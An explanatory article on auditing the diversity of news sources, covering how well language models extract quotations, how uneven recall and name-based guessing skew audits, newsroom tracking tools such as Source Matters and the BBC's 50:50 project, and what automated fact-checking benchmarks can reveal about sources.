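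A narrower definition of a quotation can raise scores considerably. *DirectQuote* (2021) counts only direct quotations with at least one clause inside the quotation marks. It leaves out mixed quotations, partly because annotators easily confuse them with other parts of a sentence and so agree less often. This makes the data more consistent, but a tool built on it would miss anyone the reporter only paraphrased.

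Success rates for newsroom tools are also hard to compare. CJR reports a rate of about 89% for The Guardian's tool, which ignored paraphrases, and about 60% for the BBC's Citron, which tries to find them. Each newsroom used its own articles, and CJR cautions that Citron's 60% and the Tow Center's 94% also come from different data. The center planned to run Citron and the LLMs on the same articles, which would be a fairer comparison.

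Both sets of LLM scores are probably a little too high, because prompts often do somewhat worse on stories that weren't used to develop them. The Tow Center and Santa Clara researchers improved their prompts over many rounds, and neither team describes setting aside fresh articles for a final test. For a local newspaper, the Santa Clara scores are likely the better guide, because its stories will look more like the ones in that test.

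### Tests of newer models

As of December 2026, no published test of source annotation appears to cover a model released in 2026. Vincent and colleagues said they would test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 next. *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026), a March web summary from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, lists the same 13 models as the February report.

Current models are probably better at this task, but newer models did not always do better on the benchmark. GPT-5 found fewer statements than GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 found fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vincent and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered GPT-5's results. Yet the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found hardly any more statements than the ordinary version, and its justification score was three points lower.

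Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026) has a more recent result from an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. Rahul Bhargava, who teaches journalism there, wanted to know how often news sites leave "um" and "ah" in quotations, after the New York Times did so when quoting Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He labelled the quotations in a handful of stories by hand and used them to test several models and prompts. The best combination had precision and recall above 95%. He then ran it on 8,066 articles from a single day and extracted 36,045 quotations, eight of which contained "um".

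A handful of stories is too few to show whose words the model misses. If they contained 60 quotations, for example, 95% recall would mean three misses. Bhargava acknowledges that a larger project would need more hand-labelled stories and repeated runs. He did reread every story in which the program had found an "um" or an "ah". This would reveal a wrong speaker or an invented quotation, but not a quotation the model had missed.

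### How uneven recall distorts an audit

Vincent and colleagues think newsrooms could already use the best models to track how much they rely on experts compared with other people, since models identify people's titles well. But the measured ratio of experts to others also depends on whether the model finds both groups' statements equally often.

Take an invented month of coverage at the Courier, with 60 statements from officials and 40 from residents. Suppose that reporters mostly quote officials directly and by name, and the tool finds 95% of their statements. They often paraphrase residents, sometimes only as "neighbours", and the tool finds 65% of those statements. It lists 57 statements from officials and 26 from residents, so the officials' share appears to be:

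57 ÷ (57 + 26) = 69%

The real share of statements from officials is 60%. Overall recall is 83%, about the same as the best score in the benchmark, so the editor could not tell from it that the tool's share is wrong. A tool that found only 70% of each group's statements would be better for this purpose, even though it would miss many more of them, because it would list 42 from officials and 28 from residents, which gives the correct share.

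In the Tow Center's first test, ChatGPT often missed statements from documents and organisations. In coverage that relies heavily on official reports, a tool with this weakness could understate the share of official sources rather than exaggerate it.

Comparisons over time are safer as long as recall stays the same. If the Courier changed its reporting so that each group made 50 statements, the same tool would show the officials' share falling from 69% to 59%, close to the real drop of ten points. But suppose the paper kept the old balance of statements and began to quote residents directly, which raised the tool's recall for them to 85%. The tool would list 34 of their statements instead of 26, and the officials' share would appear to fall to 63%. Switching to a different model could have a similar effect.

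An editor can correct for this by annotating a sample of her own stories by hand and calculating recall separately for each group. If the tool's list contains no false entries, dividing each group's count by its recall gives the real count (57 ÷ 0.95 = 60 and 26 ÷ 0.65 = 40). The sample has to be reasonably large, because with only 20 statements from residents, one more or one fewer miss changes their recall by five points and the estimate of 40 by about three statements.

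### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Audits by gender or ethnicity have a further source of error, because DIANES and Santa Clara's WordPress toolkit for newsrooms both guess these traits from names. According to Vincent's January 2024 article, *SCU Releases V3 of Journalism Source Diversity Audit Toolkit for WordPress Newsrooms*, the Santa Clara program was trained to guess race and ethnicity from the 2017 records of nearly 13 million Florida voters, who had reported their own race, and from 2010 census figures on surnames. For gender, it uses only the first names in the Florida records.

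The original release sorted people into white and non-white. Version 3 suggests one of four groups: white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Newsrooms also asked for age and sexual orientation, but the program does not suggest these, so staff have to enter them by hand.

The program can't make a correct suggestion for a Native American source because none of its four groups fits. Names in Florida may also be a poor guide to names in Wisconsin or Seattle, where newsrooms tested the toolkit. The software sometimes attributes a quotation to the wrong person, so even a correct suggestion about that person describes someone who didn't say it.

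A name also can't show how people describe themselves. Quinn Diaz, the advocate in the Florida story about transgender people, uses "they", and the article does too. A program that looks only at the first name misses this better evidence, but an LLM that reads the whole story could use it. In *Testing Generative AI for Source Audits in Student-Produced Local News*, Bhargava, Hadjis and Heckman (2024) tried using ChatGPT to measure the gender and social standing of people quoted by a university-based news outlet.

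Wrong guesses do not necessarily cancel out in the totals. Suppose a newspaper quotes 90 white people and 10 Black people, and a program labels 10% of the white people as Black and 40% of the Black people as white. It will report 15 Black sources, nine of whom are white, for a precision of only 40%. The newspaper's sources will look more diverse than they are.

In a notice at the top of each article's annotations, Vincent and his team warn users that the data on gender and community are suggestions and "by no means definitive". They add that "People are not reducible to data/categories", and recommend checking the suggestions against what sources have told the newsroom about themselves and correcting them where necessary.

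Staff can record that they have reviewed an article. Wisconsin Watch, one of the newsrooms that helped develop the toolkit, keeps verified information about its sources in a spreadsheet and uses it to confirm or override the toolkit's guesses. But a newsroom can also set the toolkit to annotate new articles automatically, and the monthly charts include all annotated articles, whether or not anyone has checked the guesses.

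## Do source audits change how newsrooms work?

Newsrooms audit their sources in the hope that reporters who see the totals will call different people. Some have reported large changes after they began counting, but they mostly did the counting themselves and had no similar newsroom without an audit for comparison.

There is some reason to expect source audits to change newsroom practice, because journalists' habits differ from their stated preferences. *Counting on Diversity* (Grannan, Toff and Searles, 2025) recounts experiments in which journalists expressed a preference for non-white experts, although the experts they quote are disproportionately white, male full professors at prestigious universities. In an Associated Press survey of 750 journalists, most considered race and ethnicity the most important kind of diversity among sources, yet nearly half said they rarely or never asked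 for experts of colour. On deadline, it is easier to ring someone who has given a usable quote before. An audit can make reporters notice this habit, but they still have to find other experts to quote.

### Three ways to count sources

Grannan and colleagues studied what 23 news organisations had said publicly about tracking their sources, and spoke to some of the people who do this work. The researchers distinguish retroactive audits, real-time tracking by reporters, and automated monitoring, though many newsrooms combine these methods.

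A retroactive audit is a review of a sample of stories after publication. KUT, a public radio station in Austin, Texas, hired a part-time consultant to review three months of stories. The consultant asked the reporters about their sources, then contacted the sources to fill the gaps. The consulting firm Impact Architects audited KUOW's sources in Seattle using visual cues, descriptions in the stories and online research. Wisconsin Public Radio emailed a survey to the people it had interviewed. People describe themselves more accurately than a consultant can, but those who answer a survey may differ from those who don't.

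With real-time tracking, reporters ask sources about themselves while reporting a story and enter the answers in a spreadsheet or form. The feedback usually comes later, when somebody adds up the entries.

Automated monitoring uses software to find the sources in a story and estimate their characteristics. If the software runs inside the newsroom's content management system, the program reporters use to file and publish stories, it can give feedback while they still have time to call another source. DIANES, the Santa Clara tool for WordPress, works this way. It has to estimate sources' gender and race from their names.

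| Approach | What it can measure | When feedback arrives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive audit | Whatever an auditor can still establish, including each source's role in the story | After publication, often as a single report | Details that nobody asked about at the time, or that only a departed reporter knew |
| Tracking by reporters | What sources say about themselves, in categories the newsroom chose in advance | Usually after publication, in periodic totals | Sources whom reporters never enter |
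| Automated monitoring | Who appears in every story, with guesses at gender, age and some ethnic groups | As early as the first draft | Sources the software overlooks and traits it cannot guess |

A consultant's audit requires the least work from reporters, so they may find it easy to ignore. Chalkbeat's *We're launching a free tool for journalists to track source diversity*, which draws on conversations with 58 journalists, concluded that continuous audits are better than occasional or retroactive ones. It is less clear whether reporters need to do the work themselves. Grannan and colleagues cite a Chalkbeat editor who found that automation did not make reporters care less about whom they quoted. They also cite research at the Philadelphia station WHYY suggesting that hands-on work might make reporters care more.

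### Dex and Source Matters

NPR, the American public radio network, has tracked its sources since 2013. In 2021 it launched Dex, a contact list and source tracker inside its content management system. Grannan and colleagues treat Dex as the leading example of automated monitoring. But according to Shang and colleagues, reporters and editors submit the information about their sources and later pull up reports. If so, Dex has the same main weakness as a spreadsheet, because it records only what staff enter.

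NPR was still using Dex in August 2024, when Grannan and colleagues described it in an article for Poynter (2024), a journalism institute. The chair of a congressional hearing also spoke of it in the present tense in March 2025, according to Rev's transcript, *PBS and NPR Leaders Testify in House Hearing*. It is unclear whether NPR still uses it at the end of 2026.

Source Matters, which the American Press Institute launched in 2021, is available to any newsroom. It scans a news site's feed of published stories and identifies the people in them. According to the American Press Institute's *Source Matters* page, staff then enter each person's details or email the person a survey, and the system saves the answers for next time. Each newsroom chooses its own categories. At the launch, the American Press Institute promised that the tool would detect "all the sources in all of your stories", but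 Grannan and colleagues report that it finds most but not all named sources and lists some people who are not sources, whom staff have to remove.

Even an imperfect list has an advantage over a spreadsheet, because an editor can see how many sources have no details and whose stories they come from. About 20 news organisations used Source Matters in October 2023. The American Press Institute reports that newsrooms documented 239,875 sources with it in 2025, but does not say how many of those entries include the details that people have to supply.

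In 2023 the institute gave 12 local newsrooms free access in return for a commitment to make their source data public. This could have made the newsrooms more accountable to readers. A resident could check a newspaper's promise to cover the whole town against the paper's own figures, which isn't possible when only the editor sees the dashboard. Vu's *Testing API's source tracking tool with local newsrooms* reports that, in most cases, newsrooms found during the trial that white men between 35 and 54 who held official positions dominated their coverage. A Vermont newsroom that tracked its sources for two weeks found that it rarely included people from poorer backgrounds. One in San Antonio, Texas, tracked its sources for a month and found too few from certain city council districts.

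Vu gives no figures for these gaps and does not say whether any newsroom had published its data yet. Reporters also took little part in the tracking. The trial therefore shows that local newsrooms can learn something specific from a short count of their sources, but it provides little evidence about whether they acted on what they learned or were accountable to their readers for it.

### What the counts have shown

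Most audits have confirmed what earlier researchers found by hand. Current's *Public radio's efforts to track source diversity* (2018) reported that NPR's latest studies had found its staff and sources "persistently white". Worldwide, women make up 26% of the people seen or heard in the news, according to UN Women's *Half the world, only a quarter of the news* (2025). That share has risen nine percentage points in 30 years but has barely changed in the last 15.

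Bette Dam, a Dutch journalist who lived in Kabul for 15 years, was more interested in how powerful reporters' sources were. For her doctoral research, she and her team hand-labelled every quotation in about 1,500 New York Times and Associated Press articles on the war in Afghanistan. They separated civilians from the military, and people speaking from Afghanistan from those commenting from the United States. They also distinguished spokespeople and senior officials.

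CJR reported in November 2025 that nearly 70% of the sources came from elite circles, mostly governments. Civilians made up a small share and usually appeared as witnesses to violence. An earlier CJR report on the same research gave preliminary figures for American officials alone, who made up more than 60% of the Associated Press's sources and about half of the Times's. The later figure is higher partly because it also includes the Afghan government elite. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett found a similar pattern in the Times's coverage of CIA operations in Nicaragua in the 1980s, where US government institutions supplied more than 600 of almost 900 opinions.

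Dam argues that this reliance on officials led reporters to miss the most important story of the war. According to Journalismfund's summary of her work, the Taliban had surrendered shortly after the September 11 attacks, following negotiations with Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's interim leader, but the US defence secretary dismissed the deal and it virtually disappeared from the news. The count shows whom the reporters relied on, but Dam needed evidence from Afghanistan to show that those sources gave a misleading account. A newspaper might quote officials 70% of the time and still get the story right, particularly if it checked what they said.

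The Unheard project aims to extend her count from 1,500 articles to more than 70,000. Its developers also want the tool to help newsrooms audit a story as it unfolds and to suggest alternative sources. The Pulitzer Center, which funds the project, hopes data will let journalists discuss their profession's blind spots without accusing one another. The results published so far concern how well models extract quotations from 20 old articles. They contain no evidence on whether editors would change anything after seeing such an audit.

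*A Case Study in an A.I.-Assisted Content Audit* (Bhargava, Hadjis and Heckman, 2024) used an older ChatGPT model to analyse 654 stories in The Scope, a university-based outlet that covers neglected communities in Boston. The model extracted 5,084 quotations from 1,388 speakers, at a cost of six dollars. The researchers identified gender from the pronouns in the stories to avoid guessing from names. Women made up 57% of the speakers, men 38% and people using "they" 5%.

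Only 7% of the speakers appeared in more than one story. Boston's mayor appeared most often, in 31 stories. Bhargava and colleagues take the low rate of repetition as a sign that The Scope is hearing from many residents. That is plausible, but the true rate would be higher if the software failed to recognise two versions of a name as the same person.

The audit also showed thin coverage of several neighbourhoods that The Scope had promised to serve, including Mattapan and Roxbury. Its editors planned to give these areas more staff attention and were considering organising reporters by area, either alongside or instead of by subject. The Scope has no second audit to show what came of these plans. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge their stake in the outlet, since two teach there and the third edits it. They counted the high share of women as a success for its mission, but point out that most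 of its reporters are women and that the period included a mayoral race with several women candidates.

### Did sourcing change after newsrooms began counting?

WHYY offers the most detailed before-and-after account. In 2018 the station audited three weeks of local programmes, chosen at random from a three-month period, and found that 80% of the sources were white and 4% were Black. A little over a year later, just under 65% were white and 26% were Black, according to CJR's *Sourcing Diversity* (2019), written by a researcher who followed the project for a year and a half. About 34% of Philadelphia's residents are white and not Hispanic, but the station estimated that 67% of people in its wider coverage area were white.

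Besides counting its sources, WHYY trained its staff, sent reporters to meet residents, and asked each team to try a way of finding new sources. Under one proposal, each reporter would meet an unfamiliar person or organisation on the beat and find alternatives to two regular sources. Editors extended some deadlines, and one held back a story about police in schools until the reporter had spoken to parents of colour. These efforts may explain any change in sourcing better than the audit does.

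The two counts also differ in method. The project's team produced the first from a sample of dates, while the second was a running total from a form that reporters were supposed to fill in themselves. The share of people recorded as neither white nor Black fell from 16% to about 9%, which CJR does not explain. If that group included people of unknown race, better records could account for part of the rise in Black sources.

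In the BBC's much larger 50:50 project, programme teams volunteer to count the men and women who contribute to their output, and compare their monthly percentages with other teams'. Each March the BBC holds a challenge and publishes how many teams reached at least 50% women.

| Year | Share reaching 50% women | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 75% | News, current affairs and topical teams that had been counting for a year |
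| 2021 | 70% | 578 sets of data from across the BBC |
| 2022 | 61% | Teams monitoring gender |
| 2023 | 56% | Participating teams in News, Content and Nations |
| 2024 | 48% | 470 teams that shared data |

The first figure comes from Press Gazette, a trade publication, which treated it as a success for the project. FIPP's *BBC 50:50 Project sees strong progress on disability and ethnicity representation* reports that the 2022 share was still up 26 per cent since teams began monitoring in 2017. But the share has fallen in every set of results since the 70 per cent reported in FIPP's *Latest BBC 5050 Project results reveal significant progress on gender equality*. The BBC's *Impact 2024* (2024) presents the newest figure without mentioning the decline.

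These numbers could have fallen without women losing airtime at the BBC. The project grew from 84 teams at its launch in April 2018 to 760, and newer teams may have started from a lower level. A team with 49% women also misses the target just as a team with 20% does, so a small drop among many teams near the target would produce a large fall in the published share. For the same reasons, the high early figures were weak evidence that counting had worked. A stronger test would follow the average percentage of women in the same teams over several years, including months without a challenge.

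The project also leaves out people who are central to the news, such as the prime minister. The BBC's *50:50 The Equality Project* says this is because teams should measure what they control. A producer can choose which economist to interview, but not who runs the Treasury. The rule is fairer to producers, but a programme can meet the target while men still do most of the talking. UN Women's 26% covers the subjects of stories as well as their sources, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

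Outsiders who count sources have found less change. Bhargava and colleagues recount that the Gender Gap Tracker, a program that counts the men and women quoted in news text, showed outlets quoting men about three times as often as women across different periods, despite journalists' efforts. Such a count avoids the problem of newsrooms assessing themselves, but it doesn't isolate the effect of audits, since a newsroom may make an effort without counting its sources.

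Grannan and colleagues conclude that tracking alone is unlikely to change whom journalists quote. This seems right on current evidence. The newsroom with the clearest reported change combined counting sources with training, time and pressure from a senior manager, and nobody has separated their effects.

### When progress depends on who fills in the form

A newsroom's figures can improve even if no reporter changes a single call. Take an invented year at the Courier, the small-town newspaper. Ten reporters each quote 20 people a month. Half of the sources of five reporters are women, while for the other five the share is 30%. In January everyone fills in the form:

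(50 + 30) ÷ 200 = 40% women

By June the novelty has worn off. The five reporters who quote more women also care more about the project, and still enter everybody. The others enter only one source in five, or 20 of their 100 sources, including six women:

(50 + 6) ÷ 120 = 47% women

If those five stop altogether, the recorded share reaches 50%. The editor could announce that the Courier has reached parity, though women still make up 40% of its sources.

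Grannan and colleagues warn of this pattern. With a spreadsheet, nobody knows how many sources are missing, so an editor can't tell a change in reporting from a change in record-keeping. Source Matters reduces the problem by listing the sources even if nobody adds their details. The Courier's editor would see 80 incomplete entries in June and could ask the five reporters about them, or fill in a random sample herself.

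Selective record-keeping would have to be extreme to explain all of WHYY's results. If Black people were still only 4% of its sources in 2019, staff would have had to record every Black source and only about 12% of everyone else to arrive at 26%, which seems unlikely. The fall in the white share is easier to explain this way, because staff would have had to record all their other sources and a little under half of the white ones. WHYY therefore probably did begin to quote more Black people, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

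### What reporters object to

The most common complaint about source audits is that they take time. Reporters in the Source Matters trial had to identify, check and record sources while meeting tight deadlines, and many didn't. Newsroom leaders suggested ways to reduce the work, such as emailing sources a short survey after the interview, printing a QR code on business cards, or giving the data entry to one person. Others recommended setting aside time for it, with free coffee or pizza. These remedies help, but most still take staff time.

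Some reporters also dislike asking the questions. At WHYY, several worried that a request for sources of colour would make people feel like tokens, and one had learned that "it's not what you are, it's who you are". The station's trainer advised them to explain first that they wanted to represent all of Philadelphia, and to say how they would use the answer. Newsrooms generally tell sources that they do not have to answer.

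Quotas caused more disagreement, because reporters do not control who holds the relevant jobs. A WHYY journalist said that every professor in the region on that beat was a white man. Another asked how to represent people of colour in a story about cyclists if most of the cyclists were white. The trainer replied that choosing to quote a professor affects the race and gender of sources, and that people outside universities may have the expertise a story needs. He also advised against matching the population exactly. A newsroom that did so would hardly ever quote a Native American, for example.

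The trainer's reply is more convincing for some stories than for others. A reporter covering residents' experiences of rising rents can choose from hundreds of people, while one covering a judge's decision can add other voices but can't replace the judge. A single target for all beats would penalise court reporters for relying on sources they can't replace, which supports the BBC's decision to leave such people out of its count.

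Uri Berliner, then a senior editor at NPR, raised a different objection in April 2024, arguing that the network's emphasis on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation had fed an "absence of viewpoint diversity" (Michigan Public, 2024). In an interview quoted by Fox News, he said he would not have minded the tracking system if NPR had also looked at people's perspectives. NPR's editor-in-chief, Edith Chapin, defended inclusion in sourcing as critical to telling "nuanced stories", according to a memo in *NPR's top editor strikes back at internal critic* (Kennedy, 2024).

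Berliner has a point that demographic counts leave out viewpoints. An audit would record two people of different races as diverse even if they gave the same opinion. But viewpoints are hard to audit, since most people's views on a zoning plan do not follow from their party. WHYY's first audit recorded political affiliation where the team knew it. Asking every source about it would make interviews more intrusive and strengthen the objection about time.

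Managers can also use audits to monitor individual reporters. Source Matters lets them filter the data by journalist, which the American Press Institute considers essential because "change happens at the level of individuals". WHYY's managers discussed tying progress to annual evaluations. Vu, by contrast, describes the 12-newsroom trial as a way for journalists to examine their own work, without strict obligations, and relays advice to let reporters see and interpret their own data.

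Using source audits in pay reviews can make them less reliable for helping reporters understand their own habits. Reporters have little reason to misreport their sources when they are only curious, but they have a reason to leave out awkward entries when their pay review depends on the total. Each reporter's figures also rest on a small number of sources. If a reporter quotes 20 people in a month, one more woman among them raises the share of women by five percentage points, which may only reflect who answered the phone.

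### How a target can produce token quotes

A count of sources gives the same weight to someone whose account shapes a story and someone who supplies one sentence at the end, so reporters can meet a target without much reporting. Suppose the Courier publishes 20 stories in a month, each quoting three officials and no residents, and the editor decides that at least a quarter of sources must be residents. Reporters add a resident's reaction to every story, which meets the target because residents are now 20 of 80 sources. But the officials still decide what the stories are about, and if each official is quoted for 100 words on average and each resident for 15, residents have less than 5% of the quoted words.

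Something similar can happen even when journalists mean well. In Germantown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, residents asked a WHYY reporter why the station kept quoting the same community leader. He answered that "she gives good quotes". The leader, who was in the room, said she often told journalists to talk to someone else. Each interview with her would have improved the station's audit figures without adding a new source.

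Quoting more people from a community also does not guarantee that the coverage is useful to them. Several of WHYY's journalists of colour said that the station's stories were about their communities but not for them. One complained of reports that told residents about problems they already knew about. Such a story would still score well in an audit if it quoted enough residents. An audit of quoted sources can also miss a lack of diversity in photographs. WHYY's tracker did not cover images, and a freelance photographer's pictures of the Women's March in Philadelphia showed only white women, though the station's own reporter had photographed people of colour there.

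Newsrooms can spot token quotes more easily if they record more than each source's identity. WHYY's first audit noted whether each source was an expert, a person affected by events, or someone giving a reaction. The tracker that MPR, Minnesota's public radio network, introduced in February 2021 also records the source's role. An editor could use these records to see whether all her experts were officials and whether residents were quoted only for reactions. Software could add how many words each person gets and how often the same names return, which Bhargava and colleagues measured for The Scope. Software is less reliable for judging what a person contributed, since models handled source justification worse than any other part of the Santa Clara scheme.

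### Why audits say little about anonymous sources

Grannan and colleagues point out that source tracking systems focus mostly, if not exclusively, on named people. This is partly because a program can recognise "Ellen Ortiz" in two stories and store her details, but it can't determine whether "a senior official" in one story is the same person as "a senior official" in the next.

Audits of named sources don't give editors a count of anonymous ones. This omission matters most in reporting where readers know least about the sources. According to a column by NPR's public editor, carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), the network's Washington reporters most often use anonymous sources to break or advance a big story. Audiences can't judge these sources' credibility and have to trust the journalist instead.

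A tool that identifies sources by name can overstate or understate how much a story relies on officials. In the Courier's story about the town's water, it would list the mayor and the resident, and perhaps the director whose email leaked. It would omit the employee who revealed the high lead readings, so the story would look more dependent on officials than it was. In a story based on three anonymous White House aides, the same tool would make officials look less important than they were. No tool that reads only the published text can detect off-the-record briefings, which can shape a story without appearing in it.

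Unheard lists unnamed speakers, so it could count some that the newsroom trackers miss, but it would not show whether the reporter had promised them anonymity. A newsroom could ask its reporters to record each anonymous source under a broad role, such as "hospital employee", and to note whether the story explained why the source was unnamed. Recording the age, ethnicity and home district of a nurse who spoke in confidence would be much worse, because those details might identify her.

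### Audits since the retreat from diversity programmes

Many American newsrooms began or expanded audits as part of their diversity programmes after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. In a survey of 136 news leaders that year, more than four in ten said their organisations monitored the diversity of their sources. Being part of diversity programmes gave the audits money and support from managers, but it also tied them to a cause that became a political target.

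In March 2025, the chair of a congressional hearing attacked NPR's tracking system, telling NPR's leaders that the software "embeds DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] into the fibers of its content" and that it sounded like racism. In July, Congress ended federal funding for public broadcasting. The tracker was one of many complaints about NPR, and there is no good reason to think it decided the vote.

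Losing federal funding may affect audits more than the criticism does. WHYY's *NPR news chief announces she's leaving days after Congress kills federal funding* reported that NPR typically receives less than 2% of its funds from federal sources, but planned to cut its budget by $8 million to reduce the fees of the worst-affected stations. Local stations did much of the early work on audits, often with a consultant or a part-time employee. A station short of money might cut that position without deciding that audits were a mistake.

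It is unclear how many newsrooms have stopped auditing their sources. Source Matters is still operating, and the American Press Institute reported six new newsroom partners in 2025 across its source-tracking and audience-analytics tools. The institute still advertises Source Matters as a way to track "dimensions of diversity" and make coverage more relevant to audiences. The number of outside organisations using the BBC's 50:50 method fell from more than 150 in the BBC's 2023 results to 50 by April 2024, and 20 of those 50 shared their data. That decline came before the American political changes of 2025, so they can't have caused it.

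Critics of diversity programmes may find some kinds of audit easier to accept than others. Neither Dam's count of officials and civilians nor San Antonio's count by council district requires reporters to ask anyone's race. Both address an old complaint that journalists listen mainly to people in power. An editor can tell from job titles alone whether her paper relies too heavily on city hall, but not whether women or minority residents are missing from its pages.

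## What can automated fact-checking tell us about a source?

A source audit counts a truthful source and a liar in the same way. Automated fact-checking might tell them apart, because it compares what people say with other evidence. But the software usually rates a claim, not the person who made it, and an editor needs to know more about a source than whether one claim was true.

### From a claim to a verdict

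CheckThat! is a series of research competitions in automated fact-checking. Its organisers divide the work into five steps, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). The software selects a claim worth checking, looks for an existing fact-check of it, gathers evidence, compares the claim with the evidence to reach a verdict, and briefly explains the verdict. One of the 2026 competitions added a step in which the software drafts the full article a fact-checker would publish.

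In the Courier's story about Millbrook's water, the software might select the mayor's claim that the tap water is safe to drink. It would probably skip Paul Hahn's "Please hold off on telling residents" because a request can't be true or false, although whether he wrote it is a factual question.

Many systems then rewrite the claim so that it makes sense by itself. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to rewrite about 72,000 claims and remove phrases such as "Social media posts claiming". This makes it easier to search for evidence, but it can also change what the software checks. If the rewrite leaves out the mayor's name, the software will check whether the water is safe but not whether she said so.

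Sources become relevant again when the software gathers evidence. An LLM writes search queries, reads the results and may search again. Much of what it finds is other people's statements, such as a regulator's report or an article quoting the mayor. If three websites repeat the mayor's press release, a poorly designed system may count them as three independent sources. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tried to prevent such mistakes by turning the news agency AFP's fact-checking guidelines into instructions that an LLM consults while it works. Some of these instructions explain how to judge whether sources are independent.

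Chen and colleagues tested the instructions on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had already judged. The four possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 75%, and the best of the four models reached 77%. Most of the improvement came from better searches. Earlier systems had scored between 54% and 73% when they searched for evidence themselves, but more than 81% when people supplied it.

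### Four questions about a source

An editor should ask four questions before relying on a source. The table shows what the editor could use to answer them for two of the people in the Courier's story.

| Question | The mayor, who said the tap water is safe | The anonymous employee, who said managers had known about high lead readings since January |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person exist? | The town's website | A staff pass, which only the Courier can ask to see |
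| Did they say it? | A recording of her remarks on Tuesday | The reporter's notes, which the Courier has to keep private |
| Were they in a position to know? | Evidence that the water department sends her its test results | Evidence that the employee's job gives access to the readings and to what managers knew |
| Is it true? | Independent tests of taps across the town | The January readings, and emails showing who saw them |

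We can't tell from a claim's truth or falsity whether its source was quoted accurately, exists, or had access to the evidence. The Courier may have quoted the mayor accurately even if her claim is false. An invented doctor could correctly say that lead harms children. A source may also guess right without access to the evidence, or lie despite having full access.

Software can confuse these questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had said at her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. An existing system, DEFAME, found that Barrett had shown the hearing a blank notepad, and counted this as support for the quotation. With AFP's guidance, the software checked the wording separately from the surrounding facts. It found no primary source for the words and changed the verdict from supported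 to refuted, which matched the fact-checkers' verdict.

### How well do models judge whether a claim is true?

*VeriTaS* is probably the best recent test of this question. Rothermel and colleagues gave models 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many with images or video. They excluded any evidence published after each claim, so the models could not look up the answer in a later fact-check. The models scored each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable as presented).

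With web search, Gemini 3 Flash put 90.5% of the claims in the right group (compromised, uncertain or intact), and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 89.6%. Without search, they scored 81% and 62%. Rothermel and colleagues prefer the mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily:

Mean squared error = average of (model's score − correct score)²

A model that rates a completely false claim as completely true is off by 2 points, which adds 4 to the total before averaging, while rating it "uncertain" adds only 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.18, which is what a model would get if it completely reversed one rating in 22 and got the rest exactly right (4 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.18). The researchers consider an error of 0.1 acceptable, and no model's error was that low. Newer models probably do better.

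The test claims are not quite a natural sample, because fact-checkers publish too few verdicts of "true" and LLMs wrote about half of the claims by correcting misleading ones. LLMs also converted the fact-checkers' articles into scores, although human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the scores they checked.

Many of the models were biased towards labelling claims as compromised. With search, GPT-5.2's error was 0.54 on intact claims and 0.17 on compromised ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did not have this bias. Such a bias would be a serious problem in a newsroom, where most claims are presumably true. By contrast, *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of 118,112 claims in the archives of 39 fact-checking organisations received a true verdict.

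Suppose a hypothetical tool correctly classifies 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. In an archive with 80 true claims and 920 false ones, it flags 828 false claims and eight true ones, so 99% of its warnings are right. In a newspaper with 950 true claims and 50 false ones, it flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are about sources who told the truth.

An automated fact-checker can also score highly by finding a verdict that somebody else has published. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Standard models without search had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version, but 46% of its answers linked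 to PolitiFact's own article about the claim.

GPT-4o scored 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles. These summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the summary for the claim being tested was nearly always among them. The test shows that models can apply an existing fact-check, which helps when a politician repeats an old claim but not when a source makes a new one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the claims PolitiFact checked are about whether a person said something, such as the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", but DeVerna and colleagues report no separate score for these.

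Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) come closer to assessing sources in *NewsBench*. They had journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals write standards for chatbots' answers about news, then trained AI judges to apply them. One judge sorts the cited sources into types, such as primary, scholarly or journalistic, and marks state-controlled media. Its F1 score for types was 0.75. These labels give some information about the outlet, but not about whether the person it quotes was in a position to know. Wilde and colleagues plan to deduct points for invented sources and for sources speaking outside their expertise, but have not yet done so.

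A second judge decides whether claims are true, and had an F1 score of 0.69 against the experts. It rejected many claims that the experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. The experts also found the task hard, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.39, compared with 0.83 for source types.

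Good sources did not guarantee true answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest for source quality, with 81.5 out of 100, but only 59% of its answers contained no false claim. ChatGPT scored 74.3 for source quality, yet 91% of its answers contained no false claim. The judge ran partly on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT, so its ratings may be biased towards ChatGPT's answers. None of these evaluations measures how well software can determine whether a speaker was in a position to know.

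### Invented people and invented words

Checking that a source exists and said the quoted words used to be the easier part of verification, but LLMs can now invent both sources and quotations in seconds. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the New York Times published a quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. An editor could have caught this by asking for the recording or transcript and looking for the exact words. Software that only checked whether Poilievre held those views might have missed the error, because the summary may have been accurate.

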